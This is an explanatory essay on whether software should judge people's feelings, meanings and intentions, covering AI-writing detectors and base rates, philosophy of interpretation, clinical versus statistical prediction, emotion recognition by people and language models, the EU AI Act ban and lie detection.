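# Should Machines Judge What People Feel, Mean and Intend? Probabilities, Findings of Fact and the Right to Contest

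## What an automated judgement about a person consists of

An automated judgement about a person is a conclusion that an institution reaches about them wholly or partly using software. Some of these judgements concern matters of record, such as whether a tax return arrived before the deadline. Others are interpretive judgements, which concern what a person feels, means, intends or believes, or how to understand their conduct. Developers have built systems that estimate from someone's words, face, voice or past conduct whether they are lying, cheating, in distress or likely to do harm. Teachers, judges, doctors and employers have always had to make interpretive judgements, and often get them wrong. Software can make these judgements faster and in far greater numbers.

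Detecting machine-written student essays is a good first example because the arithmetic is simple. In this invented case, a university forbids students to hand in text that a language model (a program such as ChatGPT) has produced. It runs every essay through a detector, which scores how likely it is that a machine wrote the text, and acts on any score above 0.90. One student's essay scores 0.93, and two weeks later she receives a letter stating that she has committed academic misconduct. Real students have received such letters, and the Los Angeles Times' *Inside college AI cheating wars* (2026) reports that false accusations are increasing at American universities.

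### Input, score, threshold, finding

Four steps lead from the essay to the letter. The *input* is whatever the software receives, which here is only the finished text. It excludes the student's notes, her earlier drafts and what she would answer if a tutor asked her about the argument. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, contrasts the detector, which has only words that were final before the analysis began, with an examiner in conversation, who can choose each question in the light of the last answer.

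The *score* is the number a system gives to express how likely a claim is, or how strongly a case resembles earlier cases. These are different measures, but both can be shown as a percentage. Schnell notes that "98% AI-generated" might be a probability, a ranking against some reference collection, or the estimated share of sentences that look machine-made. Turnitin, whose software checks student work, reports the last of these. Its model gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1 and labels as AI every sentence above a cut-off; the percentage on the teacher's screen is the share of sentences with that label. A figure of 60% therefore does not mean a 60% chance that a machine wrote the essay, let alone that the student cheated.

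The *threshold* is the score above which the institution acts. Someone has to choose it, and as long as people and machines sometimes write alike, every choice leads to errors. Raising the threshold means fewer honest writers are falsely accused but more machine text gets through. Jabarian and Imas (2025) describe this trade-off in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* and propose that an institution first set the highest rate of false accusations it will tolerate, which they call a policy cap, and then adjust the threshold to meet it.

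*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) shows how much a detector's setting affects its error rate. The researchers ran GPTZero, a commercial detector, on essays that applicants to an American master's programme had written before ChatGPT came into use, so practically every flag was an error. The strictest setting flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of essays, depending on the year, and the loosest flagged 1.0% to 1.6%. Because each applicant had submitted several essays, the share of applicants with at least one false flag was higher, reaching 1.4% on the strictest setting and 6.8% on the loosest. A student who submits dozens of essays over a degree risks a false flag on each one.

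The last part is the *finding*, the institution's statement that something happened or is true, on which it then acts. In the example, it is the sentence about academic misconduct. The software produced 0.93, and a person, or a rule that people wrote, turned that number into the sentence. Schnell breaks this step into stages: the text resembles machine prose, therefore a machine produced it, therefore this student used the machine, therefore she broke the rules. Each stage after the first needs further evidence or assumptions, and a detector can contribute only to the early stages.

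### An event and an intention

The letter conflates whether a machine wrote the text, which is a question about an event, with whether the student meant to deceive her teachers, which is a question about her mind. Answering the second question takes an interpretive judgement.

Even the event being judged, that a machine wrote the essay, is not clearly defined. One writer asks a language model to correct the grammar of a finished draft, another writes every sentence herself from the model's outline, and a third rebuilds each paragraph of a draft the model wrote. It is unclear which of these essays count as written by a machine. GPTZero's "AI written" label, as Isley and colleagues describe it, includes text that a person wrote and a model then rewrote, which a university might or might not want to count. Palmer (2026) reports in *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?* that academics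 do not agree on where acceptable help ends and dishonesty begins, and some teachers require their students to use AI. For that reason, Turnitin said that even a very high proportion of machine-like text "does not necessarily indicate misconduct" (quoted in Kuykendall, 2023, *Turnitin AI Detection Rates*).

Suppose that three students hand in the same machine-written text. One knew this was against the rules and hoped nobody would notice. Another assumed AI drafts were wanted because the teacher of a different course had asked for them. The third uploaded the wrong file. The detector gives all three the same score because it receives the same text, so the score can't distinguish between them. The instructions each student had received, their messages to friends and their answers in an interview might. A system that took such material as input would have relevant evidence, but it might still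 judge intentions badly.

Jessica Hullman's *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (2026) uses a toy model to show how much the answers to the two kinds of question can differ. In the model, a scientific conference wants to reject authors who let AI do their thinking. Suppose that 40% of authors write their own papers, 40% leave both the thinking and the writing to AI, and 20% work out their own ideas and have AI put them into words. Even if the detector almost never errs about who wrote the words, about a third of the authors rejected on the flag alone will have done their own thinking.

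### How often a flag is right

We can count errors on the narrower question of who wrote the text. The *detection rate*, which statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of cases with the property (here, machine-written essays) that a test flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of cases without the property (here, human-written essays) that the test flags. Suppose the invented university's detector has a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%.

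The 2% is a share of the essays that people wrote, not of the essays that the detector flagged, so it isn't the chance that a flagged student is innocent. The university needs the *predictive value*, the share of flagged cases that have the property. Calculating that also requires the *base rate*, the share of the population that has the property, in this case the share of all essays that a machine wrote.

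If machines wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, the detector flags 80 of those 100 and 2% of the other 900, which is 18. Of the 98 flags, 80 are right, so the predictive value is about 82%. If machines wrote only 20 of the 1,000, the same detector at the same threshold flags 16 of those 20 and about 20 of the other 980. The predictive value falls to about 45%, which means that more than half of the flagged students wrote their own essays.

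| Machine-written essays in 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Missed | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 14 | 60 | about 94% |
| 100 | 80 | 18 | 20 | about 82% |
| 20 | 16 | about 20 | 4 | about 45% |

With detection rate *d*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the predictive value is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)). For this detector, the predictive value is below one half when the base rate is below about 2.4%.

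The best current products have lower error rates than the invented ones. Turnitin's own tests in 2023 gave a detection rate of 84.2% and a false positive rate of 0.7%, according to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 passages by established authors, not students. Two flagged none, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to roughly 0.6%, and the third flagged 19, or 4%. All three caught nearly everything that a model wrote from a simple prompt, but missed 10% to 18% of the passages in which a model imitated a particular author's style.

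In *Heads we win, tails you lose*, Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) consider a detector that catches 90% of machine-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. They calculate that 97.5% of flagged papers would be machine-written if machines wrote 300 papers in 1,000, but only 47.6% if they wrote 10. No university knows what share of its papers machines wrote, so they argue that nobody can ever know how likely it is that a flagged paper is machine-written.

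That goes too far, because the number of flags is evidence about the base rate. At a false positive rate of 2%, the university in the example should expect no more than about 20 false flags in 1,000 essays, even if people wrote all of them. If the detector flags 98 essays, about 78 or more of those flags are probably right, but if it flags 36, that minimum falls to about 16. The same reasoning applies to real figures. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero, on its strict setting, flagged 29% of the essays from 2025, compared with at most 0.3% in any year before ChatGPT. If the error rate from those earlier years still holds, only about one flag in a hundred was false.

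The published error rates may not hold for the students being judged. Bassett and colleagues point out that students who read a lot of machine prose may come to write like it, and then error rates from older essays will be too low. The rate can also differ between groups of writers. In a 2023 experiment that Schnell recounts, seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native speakers of English, though Isley and colleagues found no such gap in their newer data. Editing can also change the scores. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 13 detectors on 135,389 pairs of documents from a professional editing service, and after editing, some detectors gave lower AI scores while others gave higher ones to the same text. A predictive value of 99% for a whole pool of applicants is an average, and it may be much too high for a student whose natural style the detector tends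 to flag.

A university can read the score itself as a probability only if the score is also *calibrated*, meaning that machines wrote about 90% of the essays that score 0.9, and likewise at every other level. Calibration depends on the population as well as the software. Suppose the developers calibrated their detector on a collection in which machines wrote half of the texts. A score of 0.9 then means that the evidence in the text favours a machine by nine to one. In a class where machines wrote 10% of the essays, the odds before anyone looks at the text are nine to one against a machine. The two cancel out, so the chance that a machine wrote an essay scoring 0.9 is 50%. Where machines wrote 2%, it is about 16%.

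### How much the software decides

The university can use the student's score of 0.93 in several ways. If the system *advises*, a tutor considers the score along with whatever else she knows and decides for herself. If it *decides unless overruled*, the finding goes on the record automatically and stands until someone overrules it. If it *decides alone*, the letter is sent without anyone having looked at the essay.

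Engineers have long treated automation as a matter of degree. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a way to choose which functions of a system to automate and how far, and warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. They separated four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. In the invented university, software always does the analysis, and the open question is who selects the decision.

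Institutions give detector results different weight, sometimes within one procedure. Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* tells teachers not to make the result the sole basis for action against a student, and the University of Melbourne requires other evidence before staff may even make an allegation. Geneva College, which Bassett and colleagues cite as an example, investigates every paper with a Turnitin figure of 25% or more. The figure is therefore enough to start an investigation, but it doesn't determine the outcome. One section of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, went further in 2026. Jessica Hullman reports that it announced it was rejecting 18% of submissions without review because a detector had marked them as fully machine-written, while it followed up with the people who had submitted another 13%.

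A system that is officially only advisory can also end up making the decisions, because a reviewer needs time and grounds to overrule a score. A tutor with 98 flagged essays and nothing to go on except the scores will probably confirm most of the flags.

People still make these judgements when there is no software. The admissions office that Isley and colleagues studied used no detector. When the researchers asked five of its staff to rate 100 essays, the staff could tell machine text from human text only moderately well. Given one essay of each kind, they would have found the machine's more suspicious about 70% of the time. They also gave lower marks for quality to the essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and for actual AI use. The office had no system for investigating such suspicions, so any penalty came without a finding that applicants could dispute.

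Who should judge (a person, a machine, or a person advised by a machine) is therefore a separate question from what the judge is deciding. Showing that a machine probably wrote an essay, for example, takes a different kind of evidence from showing that a student meant to deceive.

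## What makes a judgement interpretive

A judgement is interpretive if the right answer could differ between two cases even when recordings of the behaviour would be identical. The three students handed in the same machine-written text, but only one of them meant to cheat, so judging whether a student meant to cheat is interpretive. Judging whether an essay arrived before midnight is not, because identical recordings would always give the same answer.

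The best-known example comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, and was popularised by the anthropologist Clifford Geertz in *Thick Description* (1973). Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. A third boy copies the wink to make fun of it, and may practise his imitation in front of a mirror. A camera would record the same movement each time. Unlike the boy with the twitch, the winker acts deliberately and sends a particular message to a particular person in a code they share. He performs only one act, because contracting his eyelids on purpose, where such a code exists, is winking. Ryle called a report of the bare movement a "thin description" and a report of what the boy is up to a "thick description". With a longer recording that included what the boys had agreed beforehand, a viewer might well be able to tell the wink from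 the twitch.

A person can also intend an act under one description but not under another. Elizabeth Anscombe, another Oxford philosopher, made this point central to *Intention* (1957). The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* reprints her example of a man sawing a plank. He may know that he is sawing a plank but not that he is sawing oak or sawing Smith's plank, though all three describe the same act. Anscombe's test is to ask him why he is sawing Smith's plank, in the sense of "why" that calls for a reason. If he can truthfully reply that he didn't know he was doing that, he isn't sawing Smith's plank intentionally.

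The student who thought her teacher wanted AI drafts submitted machine-written text intentionally, but the same click broke the rules unintentionally. Anyone who accuses her of deliberate misconduct therefore has to specify the description under which she knew what she was doing. Her word alone won't settle this, because, as Anscombe notes, "I was not aware I was doing that" may be a lie.

### Explaining an event and understanding an act

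The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey drew a general distinction of this kind in 1894. He argued that the natural sciences explain events by causal laws, while history, law and the other human sciences mainly try to understand what people do through what it means in their lives. A doctor explains a fever by an infection, but to understand why someone resigned we need to know what the job had come to mean to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey* (2008) stresses that he did not rule out causal explanation in subjects such as psychology and economics.

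Max Weber, a founder of sociology, points out in *Definition of Sociology* that we can see at once that a man is chopping wood, but need to know his motive to understand why. He may be working for a wage, stocking his own fireplace, enjoying himself or working off a rage. However convincing such an interpretation seems, Weber regards it as only a plausible hypothesis until someone has compared it with the course of events. People may hide their motives from themselves, and acts that look alike can come from opposite motives.

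For Weber, a correct causal interpretation has to make sense of the conduct and also fit what experience shows about how people usually act. Without an intelligible connection, even a very exact regularity remains an "incomprehensible statistical probability". Suppose a university discovered that essays uploaded between two and three in the morning were more often dishonest. Using this pattern might improve a detector's scores, but it would not explain what any particular student was doing at that hour.

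### Why readings rest on other readings

Weber hoped to check readings against events, although he admitted that this was often impossible. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971) that the checking involves interpretation too. If someone rejects our reading of an action, we can point to other things the person who acted said and did, but this helps only if the doubter reads those as we do. If he doesn't, we can only offer more readings. Philosophers call this the hermeneutic circle.

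Emotions show how tight the circle can be. To recognise shame, we have to know what sort of situation is shameful and what sort of hiding it provokes, which is different from hiding from an armed pursuer. But we can't explain either without mentioning shame.

Taylor contrasts readings with what he calls brute data, which nobody can challenge by offering another interpretation. He accepts that some actions come close to being brute data. When a man raises his hand at the right moment in a meeting, he is voting for the motion, and anyone who doubts that he meant to can ask him. But he may also be saving his party's honour or defending free speech, and a count of hands doesn't reveal that.

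Suppose a tutor finds that the accused student wrote to a friend, "Let's hope he doesn't read it too closely." The tutor takes this as a confession, while the friend says it was a joke about a weak argument. Earlier messages may help, but somebody has to interpret those too.

Even within the circle, some readings are better than others. A dozen messages, the essay's drafts and an interview may leave one reading natural and the rest strained. Taylor suggests that a sane response may be to accept the circle, since calling it "uncertainty" sets an absurdly severe standard for certainty. But he denies that evidence can settle a reading without a competent reader. He says that someone who rejects a true theory in physics either hasn't seen enough evidence or can't follow the formal language, whereas someone who misjudges a person may have all the evidence and still miss what it means. Taylor doubted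 that explicit procedures operating on brute data could supply this competence, but the circle alone doesn't rule out a machine acquiring it.

### What a training label records

Developers usually train a system on examples that someone has tagged with the answer it should give, called a *label*. What the label records depends on whether the question is about a hidden fact about a mind, a social standard, or the meaning of words or conduct.

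Whether the student knew that the rules forbade AI drafts is a hidden fact about her mind. It doesn't depend on what her tutor concludes, and he could be wrong even if every colleague agreed with him. Feelings are less clear-cut, because someone who finds a better word for what she feels may come to feel differently. This is why Taylor calls human beings self-interpreting animals. Still, her feelings don't depend on the opinion of the person judging her.

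The label usually records what an onlooker thought, what the person said, or what an earlier panel decided, rather than the knowledge or feeling itself. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) discusses how researchers have used outsiders' labels for the "private states" of authors, such as their emotions and opinions. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer-service conversations, participants labelled their own emotions and three outsiders labelled the same messages. The outsiders labelled some messages neutral when the writers had reported annoyance, and saw desire in others when the writers had reported nothing. A system trained on the outsiders' labels would learn to predict what outsiders say, and a test against those labels would score it higher for repeating their mistakes. The writers' own reports are closer to the fact, but people lie and, as Weber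 adds, even honest self-analysis can miss the real motive.

Whether it is dishonest to submit an AI draft depends on a social standard, either a rule or what some community accepts, rather than on one tutor's opinion. The question has an answer independent of the individual judge only as far as the rule or the community has settled it.

A label can be correct because researchers set the standard for it in advance. *NormWorlds-CF* (2026) builds small artificial worlds from stated facts, rules and priorities, and a program computes every label from them. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether AI agents can work out a norm through social interaction, and a language model grades their guesses against a written description of the norm.

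Few real standards are so complete. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collected 625,000 community judgements on 32,000 real-life anecdotes and kept the spread of opinion on each, because many of them divided people. If 60% of readers condemn an act, the label records that share but not whether the other 40% are mistaken.

Other projects try to reduce the disagreement. *ValueScope* (2024), a study of norms in online communities, trained its annotators and repeatedly revised the guidelines. Agreement reached 0.56, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and the researchers considered that a solid foundation for labels. Such training can make annotators more careful, but it can also teach them all the same reading. *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (2023) had five people judge each situation and explain their answers. Another worker reviewed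 the explanations, and the researchers discarded judgements whose explanations made no sense, such as that reading a book is always great. One person's reading thus determined whether another's counted, much as Taylor would expect.

The meaning of a message can be what its writer meant by it or what its words convey to people who share the language. Weber makes a related distinction between the meaning an actor had in mind, which sociologists look for, and the "valid" meaning, which jurists look for. Conduct can have a public meaning too. Taylor's example is a subordinate's manner, which we might call respectful, cringing, ironic or insolent. These descriptions get their sense from their contrast with one another, and they apply only in a society where some people give orders to others.

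The writer's intention and the shared usage don't depend on the judge, but a label records what one reader took the message to mean, given the context that reader had. Context can greatly change that reading. Daniel Dennett's *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* describes a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which a modern writer composes a text identical, word for word, to Cervantes's *Don Quixote*, and the narrator finds the new text far richer than the original. An annotator who sees only an employee's "Of course, right away" may label it polite, while a colleague who has read the previous ten messages knows that it is insolent.

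### Five hard cases

*Pain* belongs to the class because it is something a person feels, but it needs no code or shared practice, and two people with the same injury can feel different amounts of it. Ryle thought that we assess the statement "I am in pain" mainly by asking whether the speaker is sincere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* explains that if we can rule out lying and play-acting, the question of whether she is mistaken may not arise. A sincere report is therefore about as good a label as a mental state could have. A newborn baby can't give one, so the label has to record what a nurse or a parent thought.

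Sarcasm can be labelled by what the author intended or by what readers perceived. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* cites research by Oprea and Magdy that compared the two. A moderator deciding whether to punish the author for an insult needs to know what the author intended, whereas one predicting how a post will be received needs to know how readers will interpret it.

*Consent* combines all three matters. When a patient signs a form before an operation, the signature is close to Taylor's brute data. Whether she understood the operation and wanted it is a hidden fact about her mind. Whether her signature meant yes to this procedure or only to an examination is a question of meaning, and whether the doctor pressured her too much is a question about a standard. A hospital database that lists her as having consented because she signed has recorded only the signature.

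*Remorse*, like shame, requires a person to see what they did as wrong, and it may grow or change as they understand the act better. A parole board sees a prisoner for perhaps an hour, when he has a strong reason to appear sorry, and a label taken from its decision records the board's impression of his remorse.

Only part of what institutions want to know about a *threat* is interpretive. "I'll kill you" may be a joke between friends playing a game, an outburst or a warning. What the sender meant and how a reasonable recipient would understand it are interpretive questions, but whether the sender will act on it is a prediction. A system trained to recognise messages that preceded violence would learn to predict violence, and might miss a message whose sender intended to terrify the recipient but never to carry out the threat.

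### Is every judgement interpretive?

Geertz thought that anthropologists interpret even when they seem only to be recording facts. His field notes from Morocco include a story about a trader named Cohen, who in 1912 drove home sheep that a Berber tribe had agreed to give him as compensation for a robbery. Nobody disputed that he had the sheep, but French officers didn't believe they were compensation, accused him of spying for rebels and imprisoned him. Geertz heard the story from an informant decades later. He says that what anthropologists call data are "our own constructions of other people's constructions" of what they are doing.

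According to *A confusion of tongues* (Descombes, 2002), Ryle's thick description is a thin description with adverbial information added, whereas Geertz's anthropologist has no access to thin descriptions at all. If Geertz is right, even the finding that an essay was late rests on interpretation, because it relies on conventions about clocks, deadlines and what counts as handing something in.

We can grant this and still separate the cases by degree. Once everyone accepts the upload record, they have hardly anything left to dispute about lateness, but they may still disagree a great deal about whether the student meant to deceive. Anscombe, writing about who counts as innocent in war, called it absurd to argue that there should be no line because an exact one is impossible. Weber likewise saw no sharp boundary between meaningful action and mere reaction, but still used the distinction.

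A judgement can be interpretive without being doubtful. According to notes on *Intention* from the University of Notre Dame, Anscombe observed that when we describe what someone is doing, we usually list intentional actions, many of them obvious without special verification. For example, we can see that a woman running after a departing bus wants to catch it without needing a theory of mind.

### Could a machine track the pattern?

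Philosophical behaviourists held that talk about minds is really talk about behaviour and dispositions to behave. Most philosophers now reject this, but many accept functionalism, which identifies a mental state by its causes, its interactions with other states and the behaviour it produces. If functionalism is right, believing something means fitting a certain pattern, and a machine with enough data might be able to track that pattern.

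Ryle's account of belief seems to support this, although the Stanford Encyclopedia's article denies that he was a behaviourist. On his view, Jones's belief that the earth is round consists in an open-ended list of things that Jones infers, imagines, says and does, and we needn't look for a hidden event behind them. A phone that holds years of someone's messages may contain far more of this pattern than a tutor or a judge will ever see. The objection therefore defeats any claim that interpretive judgements are beyond machines by definition.

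Interpretation is still necessary, however. Ryle points out that a man who knows French still knows it when he is too drunk or panicked to answer, so whoever applies the pattern has to decide which failures count. The items in the pattern also need thick descriptions, such as "paid the bill" instead of "moved his hand". A language model has an advantage over a camera here because it can learn from text in which people have already described actions this way, but it may also learn their misreadings. Some thoughts leave no outward trace. The London Review of Books' *Ryle remembered* notes that Ryle felt he had left silent reflection unexplained in his main book, and kept returning to the subject.

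Functionalism is also a theory of mental states, not of social standards. Even if a perfect record of the pattern showed that the student knew about the rule, thought it foolish and expected her teacher not to mind, the university would still have to decide whether what she did was dishonest.

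## How well people and machines read emotions, lies and future conduct

Researchers have compared human judges with formulas since the 1920s, long before computers could do the calculations. In one comparison, a clerk used a formula to predict the first-term grades of 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939, based only on their rank at school and their score in an aptitude test. The university's counsellors made their own predictions with the same two numbers, other test results, an eight-page form filled in by each student, and an interview. For the women, the correlation with the real grades was 0.70 for the clerk's predictions and 0.69 for the counsellors', where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For the men, it was 0.45 for the clerk and 0.35 for the counsellors, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

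The American psychologist Paul Meehl collected studies comparing clinical with statistical prediction in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction a person weighs the information in their head, and in statistical prediction a fixed rule combines it. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's tally of 16 to 20 usable studies. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the clinician or better. Nearly all the studies were about predicting success in education or training, a return to crime, or recovery from a serious mental illness.

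One of the studies looked back at 1,000 parole cases from Illinois prisons. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the length of the sentence, were in each prisoner's favour. His forecasts of success were right 76% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. But his forecasts of failure were right 69% of the time, compared with only 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists had also been free to set aside cases they found doubtful.

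Another study in the book suggests that people are better at judging details than at combining them into a prediction. Experienced readers of case files could reliably rate particular features of a client's situation, and a crude formula that combined their ratings predicted the client's later progress fairly well (a correlation of 0.52 in a new sample). When the same readers made an overall prediction from the same interviews, they did no better than chance and disagreed with one another. If that pattern is general, an institution might do best to have people interpret the details and use a formula to weigh them. Letting people adjust a formula's prediction, however, may not help. In a study of 543 students, counsellors who already knew a formula's prediction tended to do slightly worse than the formula alone, although the evidence for this was borderline.

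Meehl cautioned that the clinicians in some studies might have been poor ones, and that some researchers had tested a formula on the same cases they had used to build it. Later work still largely supported him. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinicians in 6% to 16%, with the rest roughly tied. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, concluded that even the one study Meehl had scored for the clinicians should have counted as a tie.

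Some clinicians objected that a formula treats a person as an object. Meehl replied in 1986 that it is unethical to charge someone ten times as much for a less accurate forecast because it feels warmer. That is a strong argument for using formulas to forecast grades or parole failures, which are later recorded, but none of the studies described here tested judgments of whether a prisoner was sorry.

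### What a face gives away

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research on six emotions, including anger, fear and happiness. They asked whether people who feel an emotion usually make the expected face, whether they make it only then, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but on average less than a third of the time, and they also scowl when concentrating. Using scowls to detect anger would therefore miss most cases and produce an unknown number of false positives.

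Barrett's team later studied photographs of professional actors and found that even they portrayed the same emotion with many different facial expressions and used similar expressions for different emotions, according to Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements–and neither can AI*. Some companies have tried out software that tracks job applicants' faces during interviews. The Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019) says Barrett and colleagues accept that such software may detect facial movements, but not what they mean psychologically. An interviewer who relied on the face alone would have the same difficulty, though she can usually also hear what the applicant is saying.

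### Tests with an agreed answer

Language models can also use words and context, and they do very well on standard tests of emotional understanding. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, while the people in the original studies, many of them students, had averaged 56%. One question asks what Alfonso most likely feels when an unpleasant supervisor leaves his workplace, and the expected answer is relief. Because Alfonso is fictional, the test's creators relied on expert judgment or psychological theory to set the correct answer. A high score shows knowledge of how people typically react, but a real person in Alfonso's position might instead be afraid of who the next supervisor will be.

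In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, test-takers choose from four words for each photograph of the area around a person's eyes. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) compared 100 runs of OpenAI's GPT-4o with 17,680 human results. The model averaged 90% and people 71%. On a newer version with more varied faces, the averages were 83% and 62%. But when groups voted on each answer, human groups beat groups of repeated runs of the model, and mixed groups did best.

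The voting result has two likely causes. The first is that different people make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out, whereas a model asked again tends to repeat its own. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) likewise found that models' ratings of words and pictures closely matched average human ratings but varied much less. The second is that the test favours a crowd, because its makers picked words that a panel of judges mostly agreed on, and nobody asked the people in the photographs what they were feeling. For an institution, the lack of variety in a model's answers matters as much as its average score, because the same misreading can affect every similar student at every university that uses the model, rather than one tutor's students.

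Other tests measure how well the test-taker can infer what a character believes. In a typical false-belief task, a character sees a closed bag with the wrong label, and the test-taker has to say what the character thinks is inside. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 reached human level on such tasks and did better than people at understanding irony. The same review cautions that a test valid for people may not be valid for a model, which might have seen similar stories in training. One researcher tried to avoid this problem by having an assistant write forty new tasks by hand. In these stories, too, the author decides what the character believes.

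Newer models still score lower on recorded behaviour than on written vignettes. In *E³mo-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 70% on the emotions that people expressed in single videos and 67% on the emotions that videos evoked in viewers. The best models scored only about 55% when comparing two videos. These figures compare models with one another and don't show how well people would have done.

### Tests against what people report

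Both people and machines score lower when their answers are checked against what the person herself reported. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, 123 social media users supplied 729 of their own posts and marked each as neutral or as expressing one or more of 27 emotions. Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. The researchers scored the labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the author's emotions that a reader found with the share of the reader's labels that were right. The models scored 0.40, people of the same age group, gender and race as the author scored 0.32, and people who differed more scored 0.28.

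The models' lead came from naming more emotions. They found half of the emotions that authors had marked, while the readers most like the author found 29%. But for both, only 38% of the labels they applied were right, so an employer who acted on a model's label would be relying on something no more reliable than a label from one of those readers. People can also do better than models. On a set of texts used in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), human readers matched the writer's own label about 50% of the time, while the openly available models in the study did so roughly 40% of the time or somewhat more.

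Speech gives a listener more information than text. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) used recordings of people who spoke for about two minutes and then rated their own feelings on two scales, from negative to positive and from calm to excited. Outside observers rated the same recordings. On a measure where 1 is full agreement and 0 is none, the observers agreed with the speakers at 0.35 on the first scale and not at all on the second. Models trained on observers' ratings of podcasts performed similarly. The model that analysed sound agreed with the observers at 0.48 on how excited a speaker was, but with the speakers themselves at only about 0.03.

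However, when speakers talked about something that mattered to them personally, a model's agreement with them on the first scale rose to as much as 0.8. That could be important for a counselling service, whose clients mostly talk about such things. But the same model had also classified which passages were personally significant, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its classifications.

Self-reports also depend on how researchers collect them. In a second set of recordings, the speakers rated themselves after watching the video, and their ratings agreed much better with those of the observers, perhaps because the speakers had become observers of themselves. *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* describes another method that uses video, which psychologists have used since the 1990s. Two people talk, then one of them watches the recording and reports what they were thinking and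 feeling at particular moments. Another person tries to infer those thoughts. The same procedure could test a machine on real thoughts instead of fictional ones.

### The European ban

European law already treats AI systems that infer people's emotions as too unreliable for workplaces and educational institutions. Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has banned their sale and use in these settings since February 2025, except for medical or safety purposes, such as therapy. The Act doesn't count pain or fatigue as emotions, so a company may use a camera to check whether its drivers are falling asleep.

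The recitals, which set out the reasons for the law, say that the expression of emotion varies between cultures, between situations and within one individual. They list limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as the main shortcomings of emotion recognition systems. Barrett and colleagues applied the same three criteria to faces. The recitals also cite the power that employers and schools have over the people they would be monitoring, which better software would not remove.

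Under the European Commission's guidelines, the EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work and in education covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a face, voice or typing rhythm. Software that infers an employee's mood from the words in her emails is not covered, even though models and people both do badly when researchers compare their readings of a text with what its author reports feeling. Outside work and education, the Act permits emotion recognition from biometric data but classes it as high-risk. It treats lie detectors used by police or border authorities the same way.

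### Lies

People are bad at telling when someone is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 short statements by strangers. Half the statements were lies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, people were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. The most accurate of 292 groups averaged 73%. Police officers, judges and psychologists do no better than students.

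An institution that acted on such judgements would do even worse than one might expect from 54% accuracy, because most statements are not lies. These judges detected 47% of lies and mistook 39% of true statements for lies. If one statement in ten were a lie, only about 12% of the statements they called lies would be lies, compared with 10% if they had picked statements at random. Bond and DePaulo also found that speakers look more deceptive when they badly want others to believe them, which applies to an honest student at a misconduct hearing as much as to a dishonest one.

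*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found evidence that people detect lies poorly more because lying leaves only weak signs in behaviour than because they watch for the wrong signs. People rarely relied on the wrong cues. If that were the main problem, a machine could learn the right ones. A machine may still notice things that people miss, but it can't detect a difference that isn't in the recording.

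Machines can beat 54% accuracy on familiar material, but may not do so on other material. In 2023 a team led by the psychologist Riccardo Loconte trained a language model on true and false written statements about people's opinions, memories and plans. The model did well on new statements of a kind it had trained on, but when it was trained on two kinds and tested on the third, it did little better than guessing. Outside the laboratory, a lie detector is nearly always used on new speakers and new topics, and far more may depend on the result.

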